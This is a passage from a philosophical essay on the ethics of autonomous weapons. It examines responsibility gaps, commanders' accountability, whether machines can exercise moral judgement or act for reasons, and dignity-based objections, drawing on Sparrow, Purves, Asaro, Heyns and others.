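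Learning machines disrupt this arrangement. Matthias describes an elevator system that continually adapts to the traffic in a tall building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Matthias also imagines a robot pet that learns to save its battery by galloping and runs into a small child. The makers could not have predicted either event, and the users did nothing unusual. A machine that learns by trial and error must make some errors, so the makers could not have removed them all in advance.

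None of these machines is a weapon, so responsibility gaps do not depend on killing. The underwater vehicle in case A could create one if it learned a new route at sea and hit a dinghy. Matthias thinks it unrealistic to give up such machines, and wants morality and law to find a way to deal with the gap. When an operator loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm and nobody is at fault, society just bears the cost. Sparrow's first premise rules out treating deaths in war the same way.

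Armies can avoid part of the problem by not letting a weapon learn after its tests. *Lethal Military Robots* (Royakkers and Olsthoorn, 2018) therefore separates learning robots from autonomous ones whose programs stay fixed. But even a fixed neural network can surprise people. As Matthias explains, nobody can see directly what it has learned, so engineers must infer it from the network's responses to test cases.

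### What a good test record changes

A commander can meet part of the objection with a test record. If a robot's behaviour is stable enough for testers to establish its reliability, the commander knows a good deal about what it will do. A robot that revises its own goals after the tests has not really qualified as reliable, because the test results no longer apply to it. It is therefore hard to see how Sparrow's aircraft could have a strong, up-to-date test record and still be as unpredictable as his argument requires.

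Matthias would reply that statistics do not settle who is responsible. He writes in a footnote that even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, this does not rule out errors and so does not usefully answer the question. He is right that we cannot work out from the figure whom to blame for the executive's wait. But the building's owner can see from it that some people will wait too long, and an owner who installs the system anyway has accepted that.

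Reliability also makes gaps rarer, though perhaps more slowly than it makes other failures rarer. Suppose an army carries out 100,000 attacks with one model of drone, then improves its tests and procedures and carries out another 100,000:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful attacks due to someone's carelessness | 80 | 5 |
| Wrongful attacks that are nobody's fault | 20 | 15 |
| Share of wrongful attacks that are nobody's fault | 20% | 75% |

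It is now "typical" that nobody answers for the drone's wrongful attacks, if we measure by the share of those attacks. But it would be absurd if the improvements had made the drone wrong to use. Surgery has a similar history. As surgeons become more careful, a growing share of the remaining deaths is nobody's fault, and patients are better off. So it seems more sensible to count the deaths that nobody answers for and compare that number with the number under the alternatives.

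Better test results have the awkward effect of giving a commander a better excuse when the robot makes a mistake. A commander who releases a drone that often hits the wrong vehicle is reckless and clearly to blame. But if the drone has succeeded 30,000 times in a row, the commander can say that all the evidence supported the decision.

Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, superiors answer for a subordinate's war crime if they knew of it, or should have concluded from the information they had that it was coming, and did not take feasible steps against it. Jenks and Roff (2022) note in *AI Enabled Weapons* that this kind of liability covers violations a commander could foresee, and argue that it will have to change for weapons that use artificial intelligence.

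If a drone attacks wrongly once in 1,000 attacks, a commander who authorises 5,000 should expect about five wrongful ones, but cannot know which five or who will die in them. It seems fair to hold the commander responsible for taking the risk, since the commander knew its size and took it on purpose. It is much less clear that this makes the commander to blame for the taxi driver's death.

### Child soldiers and learner drivers

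Simpson and Müller agree with Sparrow that some killings are committed by children who are too young to answer for them and whom no adult controlled. Their example is the murder of James Bulger, a British toddler, by two ten-year-old boys in 1993. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible.

They deny that child soldiers are like this. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, had children abducted and armed in and around northern Uganda. He and the adults who helped him are responsible for the killings those children committed. The same applies when the task is harmless. An adult who gives a learner driver the car keys and lets her drive off alone is negligent, and is responsible if she crashes, even though she could almost drive. By the same reasoning, a commander is still to blame even if the robot could almost decide for itself.

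That argument is convincing for robots that are not ready. But once the learner passes her driving test, her teacher is no longer negligent for letting her drive alone, and she becomes responsible for her own driving. When a robot passes its tests, the commander may no longer be negligent either, but the robot does not become responsible for anything. The analogy therefore leaves the responsibility gap open for robots that have passed.

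Simpson and Müller also say that nobody should entrust weapons to children because children lack the technical *and moral* competence to use them. A qualified robot has only technical competence. If its mission also requires moral competence, releasing it is negligent however well it does in tests, and the commander is to blame for whatever goes wrong. If the mission doesn't require moral competence, as may be true of shooting down missiles in case B, the release may involve no negligence and an error may be nobody's fault.

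They accept this last result, since their account of tolerance levels allows for some deaths for which nobody is to blame. So they mainly dispute Sparrow's first premise. They think an army can fight justly even though nobody is to blame for some of the wrongful deaths it causes, provided it imposes the risk fairly.

### Signing for it in advance

Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high military or political rank would publicly agree, before any robot went out, to answer for everything the robots did. This person would be responsible even for a killing with which they had no causal connection apart from the agreement. Champagne and Tonkens compare the arrangement to language, in which the word "chair" stands for chairs only because people agree that it does. Blaming someone who had no part in an act is normally scapegoating, but they argue that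 informed consent makes it fair. The person accepts the burden in return for the prestige of the office.

They do not endorse the weapons. They claim only that someone can take responsibility if an army uses them, and that the army should not use them if nobody is willing to. They also reject the idea that Arkin's responsibility advisor solves Sparrow's problem, because Arkin limits what the robot is free to do, and Sparrow was asking about robots without such limits. For a commander deciding whether to release an actual robot, that seems a reason to prefer Arkin's approach.

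In 2022, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard made a related proposal, which they call a *moral gambit*. *A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski 2023) reports that they would allow the use of an autonomous weapon only if a person accepts responsibility beforehand for the actions that nobody could otherwise answer for. That person must accept it as an individual, not just as the holder of an office. The person hopes the weapon will behave as intended but agrees to take the moral blame if it doesn't. Taddeo and Blanchard think this gambit is permissible for non-lethal weapons but not for lethal ones, so their proposal does not support release in case C.

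Both proposals deal with the unfairness to the officer that worried Sparrow. An officer who freely agreed to the terms has much less reason to complain than one singled out by a court afterwards. The agreement might also make people more careful, as liability can.

This could fail if an officer's promotion depends on signing, because the officer has then not really volunteered. It could also fail when a robot is very reliable, because the officer risks little by signing. If the chance of a wrongful attack is 1 in 100,000, an ambitious officer may sign without reading the test report, and then the signature does nothing to protect anyone.

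### Sharing responsibility along the chain of command

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman argues that nobody has to volunteer to take responsibility for what the robot does, because commanders already have it. Sparrow holds that when an agent acts autonomously, for ends of its own, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Schieman replies that by this strict standard no soldier has ever acted autonomously in war, because soldiers fight for the ends of a political community and not strictly for their own. Those who do the killing therefore always share responsibility with the commanders who direct them.

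Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with others from his platoon, raped a fourteen-year-old girl and murdered her and her family. Green was to blame, but so were his superiors. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and they left him in a job that gave him the opportunity. Schieman compares Green's blindness to the difference between soldiers and civilians with the limits of a capable but morally obtuse machine. A commander who knows that a subordinate has such limits must restrict what that subordinate may do.

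For machines, he points to the US Navy's Captor, a mine from the late 1970s that listened for Soviet submarines and launched a torpedo at them. It must have had some error rate, but the Navy stayed responsible for it by deciding where and when to lay it, so that few civilian ships would come near. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* proposes something similar for drones. Commanders would answer for choosing a certified system and for setting where and when it may act, but no longer for each strike.

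This account works well for most wrongful attacks, because most probably involve a warning someone missed or a limit someone should have set. It fits the rest less well. Green's superiors were to blame because they had overwhelming evidence against him, whereas the commander of a qualified robot has strong evidence in its favour. When Sparrow objects that blaming that commander would be unfair, Schieman answers "so much the worse for fairness", on the grounds that command has always been a heavy burden. An army may have good reasons to demand that much of its officers, but those are reasons to make them liable and don't show that they did anything wrong.

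The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, by contrast, thinks that the accountability gaps created by autonomous weapons matter only if they are larger than the ones armies already have. Human soldiers also kill civilians by honest mistake, and the law usually treats such deaths as accidents for which nobody is criminally responsible. Bo (2025), in *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that nobody should accept either gap as inevitable, and that the law needs rethinking. The comparison is also imprecise, because armies mostly combine people with artificial intelligence rather than replace one with the other.

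Heller is right that a rule against *all* deaths that nobody answers for would forbid human armies too. But a soldier who shoots the wrong person can usually explain what he saw and why he fired, even if no court would convict him. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability from gaps in accountability, which concern whether anyone can explain and justify what happened. A robot might leave no larger a gap in culpability than soldiers do and still leave a larger gap in accountability.

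### Deciding beforehand, in writing

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) models *advance control directives* on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. The idea is that a commander who has thought through more of what might happen is less likely to be surprised.

Before a mission, the commander would work through simulations with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow down events that happen too fast for people to follow, such as the missile defence in case B, and speed up those that unfold over weeks, such as a long underwater patrol. The resulting document would describe the robot and its weaknesses, the conditions and missions it is authorised for, the legal duties that apply, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who answers for each of its functions. It would also list the records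 the robot must keep for a later review.

Devitt keeps the usual conditions for blame. People are not morally responsible if someone coerced them, if they could not have foreseen the outcome or if they were incapable of deciding. A commander who signed the directive after seeing only part of the evidence would not be fully responsible either. The directive therefore does not assign blame for unforeseeable outcomes, but it makes fewer outcomes unforeseeable and ignorance harder to plead. If the simulations for case C included a taxi beside a convoy, the commander would have had to decide what the drone should do about it.

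Devitt admits that the medical model has a poor record. Much evidence shows that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because real illnesses rarely follow the course people planned for. She replies that engineers can limit a robot's functions, and that it won't change its mind about the agreement. But patients' changes of mind were only part of the problem, and enemies will also try to create situations nobody planned for. In one of her own examples, a sensor reports with 95% confidence that it has found a truck, but the object is actually cardboard cut-outs of wheels.

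The analogy has another weakness. A patient's signature has authority because it concerns the patient's own body, but a commander signs for what may happen to other people, and nobody in the apartment building has agreed to anything. The directive can show that the commander thought carefully about them, which is valuable, but it can't replace their consent.

### Can anyone accept blame for what they could not foresee?

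Suppose you lend your car to a careful friend and promise to pay for any damage. If she crashes, you owe the money, but your promise doesn't mean you drove badly. A person can likewise agree to be punished for whatever a robot does. That agreement settles who will be punished, and it may be fair, but it doesn't mean the person did something wrong if the robot kills someone in a way that could not have been foreseen.

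An officer who signs for whatever a robot may do, without looking at the evidence, is reckless and deserves blame whether or not anyone dies. The blame is for the recklessness, and the officer would deserve it even without signing. If the officer studied the evidence carefully and the release was reasonable, there is nothing to blame the officer for. Accepting responsibility in advance therefore adds least in the case this objection is about, where the robot is well tested and the commander is careful.

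But blame may not be the only thing that matters. A careful driver who kills a child who has run into the road has done nothing wrong, but we would think badly of him if he drove on. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, draws on Walzer's idea that leaders who use violence to prevent a greater evil are still responsible for the "moral remainder", the wrong left over even when the choice was justified. A commander could accept this responsibility without claiming to have foreseen the death. It would mean investigating, explaining, compensating the family and withdrawing the robot until someone understood what had happened. Filler adds that a commander who refuses to use artificial intelligence when it could reasonably have reduced civilian harm may also have dirty hands.

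Sparrow's first premise may require only that someone know the evidence, have the power to refuse, set the limits and stay answerable afterwards. If so, a commander can meet it for many releases. An army that cannot name such a person should not release the robot, and in that case the objection has force. If the premise requires that someone be *to blame* for every wrongful death, or nearly every one, it is too strong, because careful human armies would fail it too.

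Having a commander answer for what a robot does would not make it right to release the robot. If two commanders send identical drones over the same town under the same limits, the residents are in the same danger from both, even if only one commander has accepted responsibility.

Sparrow said that families are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. In case C, no commander can fully meet that demand. The commander can tell the taxi driver's family why the drone was sent, where it was allowed to attack and what rate of error seemed acceptable. If they ask why it fired with a taxi parked beside the convoy, the commander can give them the drone's records and an engineer's explanation of its software, but has no reasons to give because the commander did not make that decision.

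## The objection that a machine cannot judge or act for reasons

Some philosophers think that if a drone has no reasons of its own for firing, this counts against releasing it, even if it makes no more mistakes than a good soldier.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that a machine cannot exercise moral judgement, and that even a machine whose decisions were as good as a person's would not make them for the right reasons. Strawser also proposed the principle of unnecessary risk, so these arguments do not come from a general dislike of unmanned weapons.

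The three want objections that better engineering could not remove and that would not count equally against driverless cars. They mean weapons that make sophisticated decisions in a narrow field, perhaps in ways their makers cannot explain. They do not think the Phalanx gun in case B is such a weapon yet, though they say their arguments also apply to many weapons with less autonomy.

### Can anyone write moral judgement down as rules?

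Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out the argument about judgement in three lines:

1. A robot can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify that judgement, which means reducing it to a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
3. Therefore, a robot cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and his colleagues focus mostly on line 2. They rely on the philosopher John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that however carefully a code of conduct is written, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement rests on general principles at all, because the same fact can count for one act and against another. A person's enjoyment of an activity usually counts in its favour, but a torturer's enjoyment makes the torture worse.

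One can accept line 2 without agreeing with Dancy. John Stuart Mill judged actions by their effect on happiness, but he thought every rule of conduct needs exceptions. Followers of Kant need judgement to describe a planned action before they can test it against his principle. W. D. Ross thought that when duties conflict, a person can only study the situation and form a considered opinion about which duty matters more.

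Purves and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake. A soldier who takes a camera for a gun makes an *empirical* mistake. One who decides correctly but fires a moment too late makes a *practical* mistake. One who has all the facts and still decides wrongly makes a *moral* mistake. The drone in case C could make a moral mistake even if it had accurate information about how many people are in the apartment building, how far the blast will reach and what the convoy is carrying, because it could still weigh these considerations wrongly. Purves and colleagues accept that machines might make far fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers, but they expect a robot with rules and no judgement to keep making moral ones.

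A machine that cannot judge or act for reasons could still do less wrong overall than a soldier who can. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a soldier with sound judgement who is slow and misreads scenes, and so attacks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the machine would attack 150 fewer wrong targets.

A rule with exceptions can also work well where the exceptions do not come up. An exception to "Shoot down any missile heading for this ship" may never come up in open water, but several exceptions to "Attack enemy convoys" could come up in an afternoon over a town. The argument is therefore much stronger in case C than in case B, even if line 2 is true everywhere.

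### Machines that learn from examples

Line 1 is now the doubtful one. Philosophical Disquisitions pointed out in 2015 that programmers need not write down moral principles. They could give a machine a large set of sample cases and let it infer its own principles, or perhaps one day copy the workings of a human brain in software. Modern language models learn from examples, first from huge amounts of text and then, typically, from ratings of their answers.

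A defender of line 1 could reply that a trained network is still a program carrying out instructions. That is true, but the reply changes what "codify" means. McDowell denied that people could state a set of principles and then apply them mechanically, and the billions of numbers inside a network are not principles that anyone has stated. If "codify" covers anything a computer can run, line 1 holds, but line 2 becomes the claim that human judgement involves something no computer could reproduce.

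Purves and colleagues do believe something close to that. They cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that no list of instructions could capture the unspoken know-how behind human decisions, and they say that if they are right, their claims "hold for future iterations of AI into perpetuity". But McDowell's observation about codes of conduct doesn't support so strong a claim. One can agree that no rulebook captures good judgement and still think that a machine might acquire it from examples, as children seem to.

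Experiments with language models give some support to that possibility. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues had Americans rate moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. On average, participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's.

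Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) got less reassuring results in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. The models they tested had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting. Most also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their verdict. Such a model might contradict itself by answering "no" both when asked whether the drone may attack the convoy and when asked whether the drone must hold its fire.

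Both studies used old models, and newer ones may well be more consistent. But the tests were easier than case C in an important way. Somebody had already put the problem into words and picked out the facts that mattered, whereas a drone has to identify the taxi as relevant without that help.

Marking the answers is even harder. Dillion's participants judged whether advice seemed good, and people can be persuaded by a bad answer that is fluently written. Before they could score a weapon's answers, testers would have to decide which verdicts were right, as they would for surrender. If they took the verdicts from an army's past decisions, a machine that learned from those decisions would learn the army's mistakes and score well for repeating them.

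Learned judgement also makes a robot harder for the commander to check before release. The naval researchers' method depended on orders simple enough for a person to go through every possible sequence before launch. Nobody can do that with a network that decides how much danger to civilians is too much. An army may have to choose between a robot whose rules it can read and one that copes better with cases the rules don't cover.

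So the argument about rules is no longer a convincing reason to think that machines *must* make moral mistakes, though it is a reason to test for such mistakes separately. A drone could pass every test of recognising vehicles and still be bad at deciding when not to attack them.

### The racist soldier and the sociopathic soldier

The argument about reasons would still apply if machines scored better. Even if a machine gave the best possible answer to every moral problem, Purves and colleagues would deny that it did so for the right reasons.

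They illustrate the difference with an everyday example, which Dombrovszki (2021) repeats in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Giving Mary flowers is generous if the aim is to cheer her up and spiteful if the aim is to make her boyfriend jealous, though somebody watching might see no difference.

On one common account, acting for a reason takes a desire and a belief. A pilot turns back because she wants to spare the patients in a hospital and believes that her bomb would hit them. On another account, she must see some fact, such as the patients' presence, as counting in favour of turning back. Purves and colleagues think that machines cannot act for reasons on either account, because both require a mind and probably consciousness. A language model can write that it would hold fire for the patients' sake, but it could have learned to produce that sentence without caring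 about anyone, so testers cannot tell from its answers whether it acts for reasons. If a machine had the right kind of mind, the objection would not apply to it, but an army would then have to ask whether it could treat the machine as equipment.

One argument that a soldier's reasons matter, even when the soldier does the right thing, draws on the just war tradition. This body of thought, from which many modern rules of war descend, requires those who start a war to have a right intention. Christian writers since Augustine have also cared about the state of mind in which soldiers fight. Purves and colleagues extend the requirement of right intention to every decision to kill, and they support this with an example of two imaginary soldiers.

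Purves and colleagues imagine a racist soldier who hates people of a certain ethnicity and longs to kill them. When a state populated mostly by that group invades his country, he joins the army and kills many of the invading soldiers. His country's cause is just, and he obeys the rules of distinction and proportionality. They use the example to show that a soldier's reasons can be objectionable even when his conduct is not. If it is wrong to send him when an ordinary soldier is available, it can only be because of his reasons for killing.

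The example of the racist soldier alone proves little about machines, because a drone does not hate anybody. The sociopathic soldier is a closer match. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he does not see the harm as a reason against acting. He likes following orders, joins the army in a just defensive war, and kills scores of enemy soldiers within the rules. Purves and colleagues use him to show that acting without good reasons is troubling even when there are no bad ones. They argue that anyone who would rather not send him should feel the same about a robot.

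Purves and colleagues answer two replies. The first is that armies already contain some sociopaths, because screening misses them. They respond that expecting a few is different from adopting a policy of fighting with large numbers of them. The second is that soldiers act for the state, so their private motives are irrelevant. They respond that we still care about a police officer's intentions when the officer is carrying out official duties.

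People's unease about the sociopath may be about his future behaviour rather than his reasons. The example stipulates that he will keep to the rules, but this is hard to believe of such a man. People may wonder what he would do if an officer gave him a criminal order, or after he came home. A robot with a long and relevant test record might not raise these worries.

Suppose instead that a surgeon feels nothing for her patients, operates because she enjoys precise work, and has the best survival rate in the country. Many people would want her to operate on them. Perhaps surgery is different because the patient agrees to it and stands to gain. But then acting without moral reasons can't be the whole trouble with the sociopathic soldier, since the surgeon does the same. The trouble must have something to do with killing that the example does not identify.

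### How much better would the robot have to be?

Purves and colleagues claim that there is a *pro tanto* reason against using autonomous weapons for life-and-death decisions, which means a real reason that others can outweigh. They therefore do not ask for an absolute ban. A robot that was significantly better than soldiers, for instance because it made fewer mistakes, could be the right choice overall. They add that the reason against using it never disappears. Improving the robot strengthens the case for using it but does not weaken that reason.

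It is hard to say how much improvement would be enough. Suppose the soldier attacks the wrong target 20% of the time and the machine 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, using the machine would prevent 150 wrongful ones. But the objection about reasons applies to all 1,000, including the 950 in which the machine chose its target correctly. The machine is therefore the better choice only if making an attack without moral reasons is less than about a seventh as bad as making a wrongful attack. If the soldier's error rate were 6%, the machine would prevent only 10 wrongful attacks, and the objection would prevail if an attack without moral reasons were more than a hundredth as bad as a wrongful one. Purves and colleagues do not say how much weight each wrong should get, and some people would reject the idea of weighing them against each other.

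If the robot and the soldier make the same number of mistakes, giving the objection any weight at all favours sending the soldier. The commander would need some other reason to send the robot, such as the danger to the soldier's life.

The view seems stranger when applied to landmines. An ordinary mine explodes under whoever steps on it. Suppose engineers build one that recognises soldiers and spares everyone else. Purves and colleagues concede that the new mine is open to an objection that doesn't apply to the ordinary one, because only the new mine chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. They think this objection must be weighed against the fact that the new mine is much safer for civilians. Their position is consistent, but it implies that adding a sensor to spare civilians also adds a reason not to use the mine.

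Driverless cars are a problem for Purves and colleagues because a car may also have to "decide" whom to hit. They reply that people build cars for peaceful purposes and that cars rarely face such decisions, whereas an autonomous weapon would make them constantly. Dombrovszki finds neither difference convincing. He says that an army in a just war also has a good purpose, to protect innocent people and bring peace sooner. He would also count only accidental killings of non-combatants, since enemy soldiers are legitimate targets, and this makes the difference in frequency much smaller.

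The point about purpose is fair, but the one about frequency does not answer the objection, because the sociopathic soldier also kills only legitimate targets. Dombrovszki leaves those deaths out of the count, though they are the ones that Purves and colleagues find troubling.

The three are not very worried that their argument may also apply to driverless cars. They think it plausible that no autonomous system could meet the standard that decisions about life and death require. But judging by Waymo's record, keeping driverless cars off the road would leave many more people hurt. If the objection applies to these cars at all, it must be easy to outweigh. It has almost no force in case A, where the underwater vehicle may complete its mission without endangering anyone.

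### Could the commander supply the reasons?

Perhaps a robot does not need reasons of its own for killing. Nobody objects that an artillery shell has none, because the gunner who fires it has reasons.

Michael Robillard defends a view of this kind in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, describes him as holding that an autonomous weapon makes no genuine decisions. It carries out conditional orders that people wrote beforehand, and those people are responsible for the deaths. This view challenges the landmine example. If a device has no beliefs or desires, as Purves and colleagues insist, it is unclear in what sense it "chooses" whom to kill. If it does not choose, the people who built and sent it made the choice, and they had reasons.

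Dombrovszki reaches a similar conclusion from the chain of command. Commanders carry the responsibility in an army, so it may be enough for the commanders to give their orders with the right intention. He also thinks the machine's resemblance to a sociopath is unsurprising, since armies want machines that follow directions precisely, without interference from a moral sense.

Skerker and colleagues answer that a soldier chooses what to fire a gun at, while an autonomous weapon chooses its own target. That seems right, but the difference is one of degree. A gunner has reasons for firing at this target at this moment. In case B, the captain wants to stop any missile that would hit the ship, and that reason covers every burst the gun fires. In case C, the commander had a good reason to want enemy convoys destroyed, but that reason doesn't cover endangering a taxi parked beside one. If the drone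 fires, nobody's reasons explain why attacking the convoy was worth the danger to the taxi driver.

A commander can narrow this gap by considering such things before launch and limiting the mission accordingly. If the drone may attack only tanks on one empty road for the next ten minutes, the commander has probably considered nearly everything relevant to each attack.

*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (Young, 2022) also considers whether a weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commanders' reasons for deploying it. Young rejects this as a ground for preferring soldiers, even ideal ones. His main reply to Purves and colleagues is about the soldiers.

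### Soldiers who act for the wrong reasons

The sociopath compares badly with a soldier who kills reluctantly and for good reasons, but real soldiers do not always kill that way, as the Iraq survey's findings about their attitudes suggest. Young argues that it is morally better to send weapons that cannot act for the wrong reasons than ordinary troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. Judged by reasons alone, soldiers would be the better choice only if they were ideal. Even then, he thinks, one could still argue for using the weapons because they preserve human life.

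Whether Young is right depends on how bad it is to kill for no reason compared with killing for a bad one. Imagine 100 lawful killings. Soldiers would carry out 90 for the right reasons and 10 out of hatred, whereas a robot would carry out all 100 for no reasons of its own. Let each killing without reasons count as 1 unit of wrong, and each killing out of hatred as *w* units. The soldiers' total is 10*w* and the robot's is 100, so the robot is the better choice only if *w* is more than 10. Someone who thinks that killing out of hatred is only twice as bad as killing without reasons should still prefer the soldiers. If killing without reasons is not wrong at all, the robot is the better choice however rarely soldiers kill out of hatred.

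To justify preferring the robot, Young must therefore show not only that soldiers are imperfect, but also that acting for wrong reasons is much worse than acting for none, or that acting for no reasons matters very little. Neither claim is absurd. A person killed out of racial hatred seems to suffer an insult that a person killed by a machine does not, and a missing motive is arguably no fault in something that could never have had one.

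Purves and Jenkins have since conceded part of this. They and Skerker write that their objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would be a reason to welcome robots.

Skerker and colleagues now base the objection on the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not a soldier uses it. A soldier who kills out of hatred could have seen the enemy as a person whose life mattered. A robot never could, and they think it is worse placed than even a sociopath, who at least values his own life. This change protects the objection from Young's reply, because soldiers with bad motives still have the capacity, but it also makes the soldier's character much less important. A soldier who never uses the capacity may treat his enemies no better than a robot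 would, so Skerker and colleagues must explain why merely having it should matter to the people he kills. They answer that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to others who can understand what taking a life means.

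## The objection that it wrongs the people it kills

Suppose the drone in case C destroys the convoy and harms nobody else. The soldiers in the trucks were lawful targets, and the drone made no mistake. Critics who think its commander still wronged the soldiers disagree about whether the commander owed them a human decision to kill them, treatment that respects their dignity, or recognition from one person to another. If soldiers give up their protection from being killed only to others who can understand what killing means, a drone may wrong an enemy whom a pilot could rightly have shot.

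### A human decision for every killing

The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that nobody may take a human life without an informed and considered human decision about it. He distinguishes the empirical question of whether a machine could apply the laws of war as well as people do from the moral question of whether it ought to make such decisions. He answers no to the moral question, however well the machine performs.

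Asaro bases this partly on how the laws of war work. Civilians become lawful targets if they take a direct part in the fighting. To decide whether someone has done so, an attacker must judge whether the act is likely to do enough harm, whether it would cause that harm directly, and whether it is meant to help one side against the other. A man who fires a rifle to defend his family from an unlawful attack does not meet the last condition. Asaro thinks that such rules guide a person who has to interpret them, and that applying them includes considering the lives at stake, which nobody has done if a machine makes the decision, even when its answer is right.

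He draws a comparison with courts, where people on trial have a right to question a rule and its application to their case, and to appeal to human understanding. A program that reached the correct verdict more often than judges do would still deny them that right.

On this view, the attacker owes deliberation to everyone the attack may kill, including soldiers. A reliability figure measures how often the machine's answers were right, so even a perfect score cannot show that anyone deliberated. If a machine can tell soldiers from civilians better than people can, Asaro would have it advise a human. The human must also have enough time, training and information, because someone who quickly approves one target after another may be no better than an automaton.

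The comparison with courts is strained, because the soldiers in the convoy would get no hearing from a pilot either. The law also lets an army attack them simply because they belong to the enemy's forces. A single decision to bomb a barracks may kill fifty sleeping soldiers without anyone considering them one by one. If Asaro accepts that, he must be asking for a decision about each attack rather than each victim.

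It is then unclear how much one attack can include. If one decision can cover fifty soldiers in a barracks, perhaps it can also cover every enemy truck on one road during the next ten minutes. Asaro could reply that the bomber's commander has decided to attack a particular barracks, whereas the drone's commander does not know which trucks will come. That difference is real, but a narrower mission reduces both it and the gap in the commander's reasons.

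### Would an impartial machine serve the law better?

Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University in Canada, denies that a human decision at the last moment is always worth having. In *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation* (2014), he points out that nobody can stop a bullet at the skin and reconsider, so a rule requiring this would forbid guns. A commander may also judge better before a battle than during its confusion.

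MacIntosh imagines someone who must attack a few people in a room to save many others. The attacker could throw in a grenade, or could move around the room at superhuman speed with a sack of shrapnel, pushing enough pieces into one person to kill and into another only enough to maim. The injuries are the same either way, but MacIntosh thinks the second method is worse, even though it involves far more thought about each victim. He would think the opposite if the people differed in ways that mattered, for instance if one was a psychopath and another was unlikely to harm anyone again.

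That is a good counterexample to the idea that more deliberation always shows more respect. The point about bullets is less helpful to a commander. A bullet usually lands within a second or two, so the shooter's decision still suits the circumstances, whereas a drone may fly for hours before it finds a target.

MacIntosh thinks it matters more that a decision is right than who or what makes it. MacIntosh's later paper, *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016), uses the ideals of law against critics like Asaro. The rule of law is supposed to apply the same principles impartially to everyone, but people are biased, tired and weak-willed. Designers can write a machine's rules at leisure, and others can check them for bias.

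He imagines a country that wants to arm one side in a civil war but fears that its allies would use the weapons to take revenge on a rival religious group. Sending autonomous weapons that it had programmed itself might instead spare more lives and break the cycle of revenge. A fighter from the rival group could reasonably prefer the machines, since he gains nothing from the deliberation of someone who hates him. But he would have to trust the foreign programmers, who have also taken a side.

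MacIntosh admits that his argument may depend on what law is. On what he calls the rote conception, applying the law means following unambiguous rules, which suits a machine. On the deliberation conception, people argue about what the rules mean and whether they fit the case. He accepts that if this second conception is right, machines might handle only some parts of law, such as parking enforcement.

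The laws of war seem to contain both kinds of rule. Identifying an incoming missile is close to rote, unlike judging whether the danger to the apartment building in case C is excessive. MacIntosh's argument is therefore much stronger for the ship's gun than for the drone.

### Death by algorithm

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) asks whether machines can choose targets properly and, separately, whether they should. He does not require machines to choose perfectly, since people make mistakes too. But he argues that "death by algorithm" violates the rights to life and dignity even when the machine chooses correctly.

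A soldier whom the law allows an army to kill still has other rights, including the right to dignity. Heyns thinks that the attacker must treat the soldier as a separate and irreplaceable person, and that a fully autonomous weapon reduces him to an object that has to be destroyed. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against these weapons, similarly objects to algorithms that reduce people to data points.

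Part of Heyns's argument concerns mercy. In December 1943 a German pilot, Franz Stigler, came upon a damaged Allied bomber. He could have won a medal for shooting it down, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns says that traditionally the law had to permit an attack in war and a human being also had to think it warranted in that case, but an autonomous weapon removes the second requirement.

Making the robot more reliable could worsen this harm. Suppose pilots would hold their fire out of pity in 20 of every 1,000 attacks that the law permits. A robot that recognised and attacked every lawful target would have a perfect test record, and it would carry out all 20 of those attacks. If engineers programmed it to spare one lawful target in fifty at random, about as many people would live, but none of them could have hoped to move it to pity. Heyns thinks that losing this hope is itself a harm.

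The soldiers in the convoy might not have had much hope, because a pilot in a high-flying aircraft may see trucks but no faces. Heyns accepts that many people about to die in modern war have no real chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity, but he says that until now the hope of doing so has never disappeared completely.

He also objects to deciding in advance and in the abstract that people will die. He compares this to a mandatory death penalty, under which legislators decide the sentence before they know anything about the case. He cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because of the dignity of the people on board.

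These comparisons suit the taxi driver in case C better than the soldiers. The airline passengers were innocent, and a judge can consider what a particular defendant deserves. But as Heyns himself notes, the laws of war let commanders target soldiers as a category.

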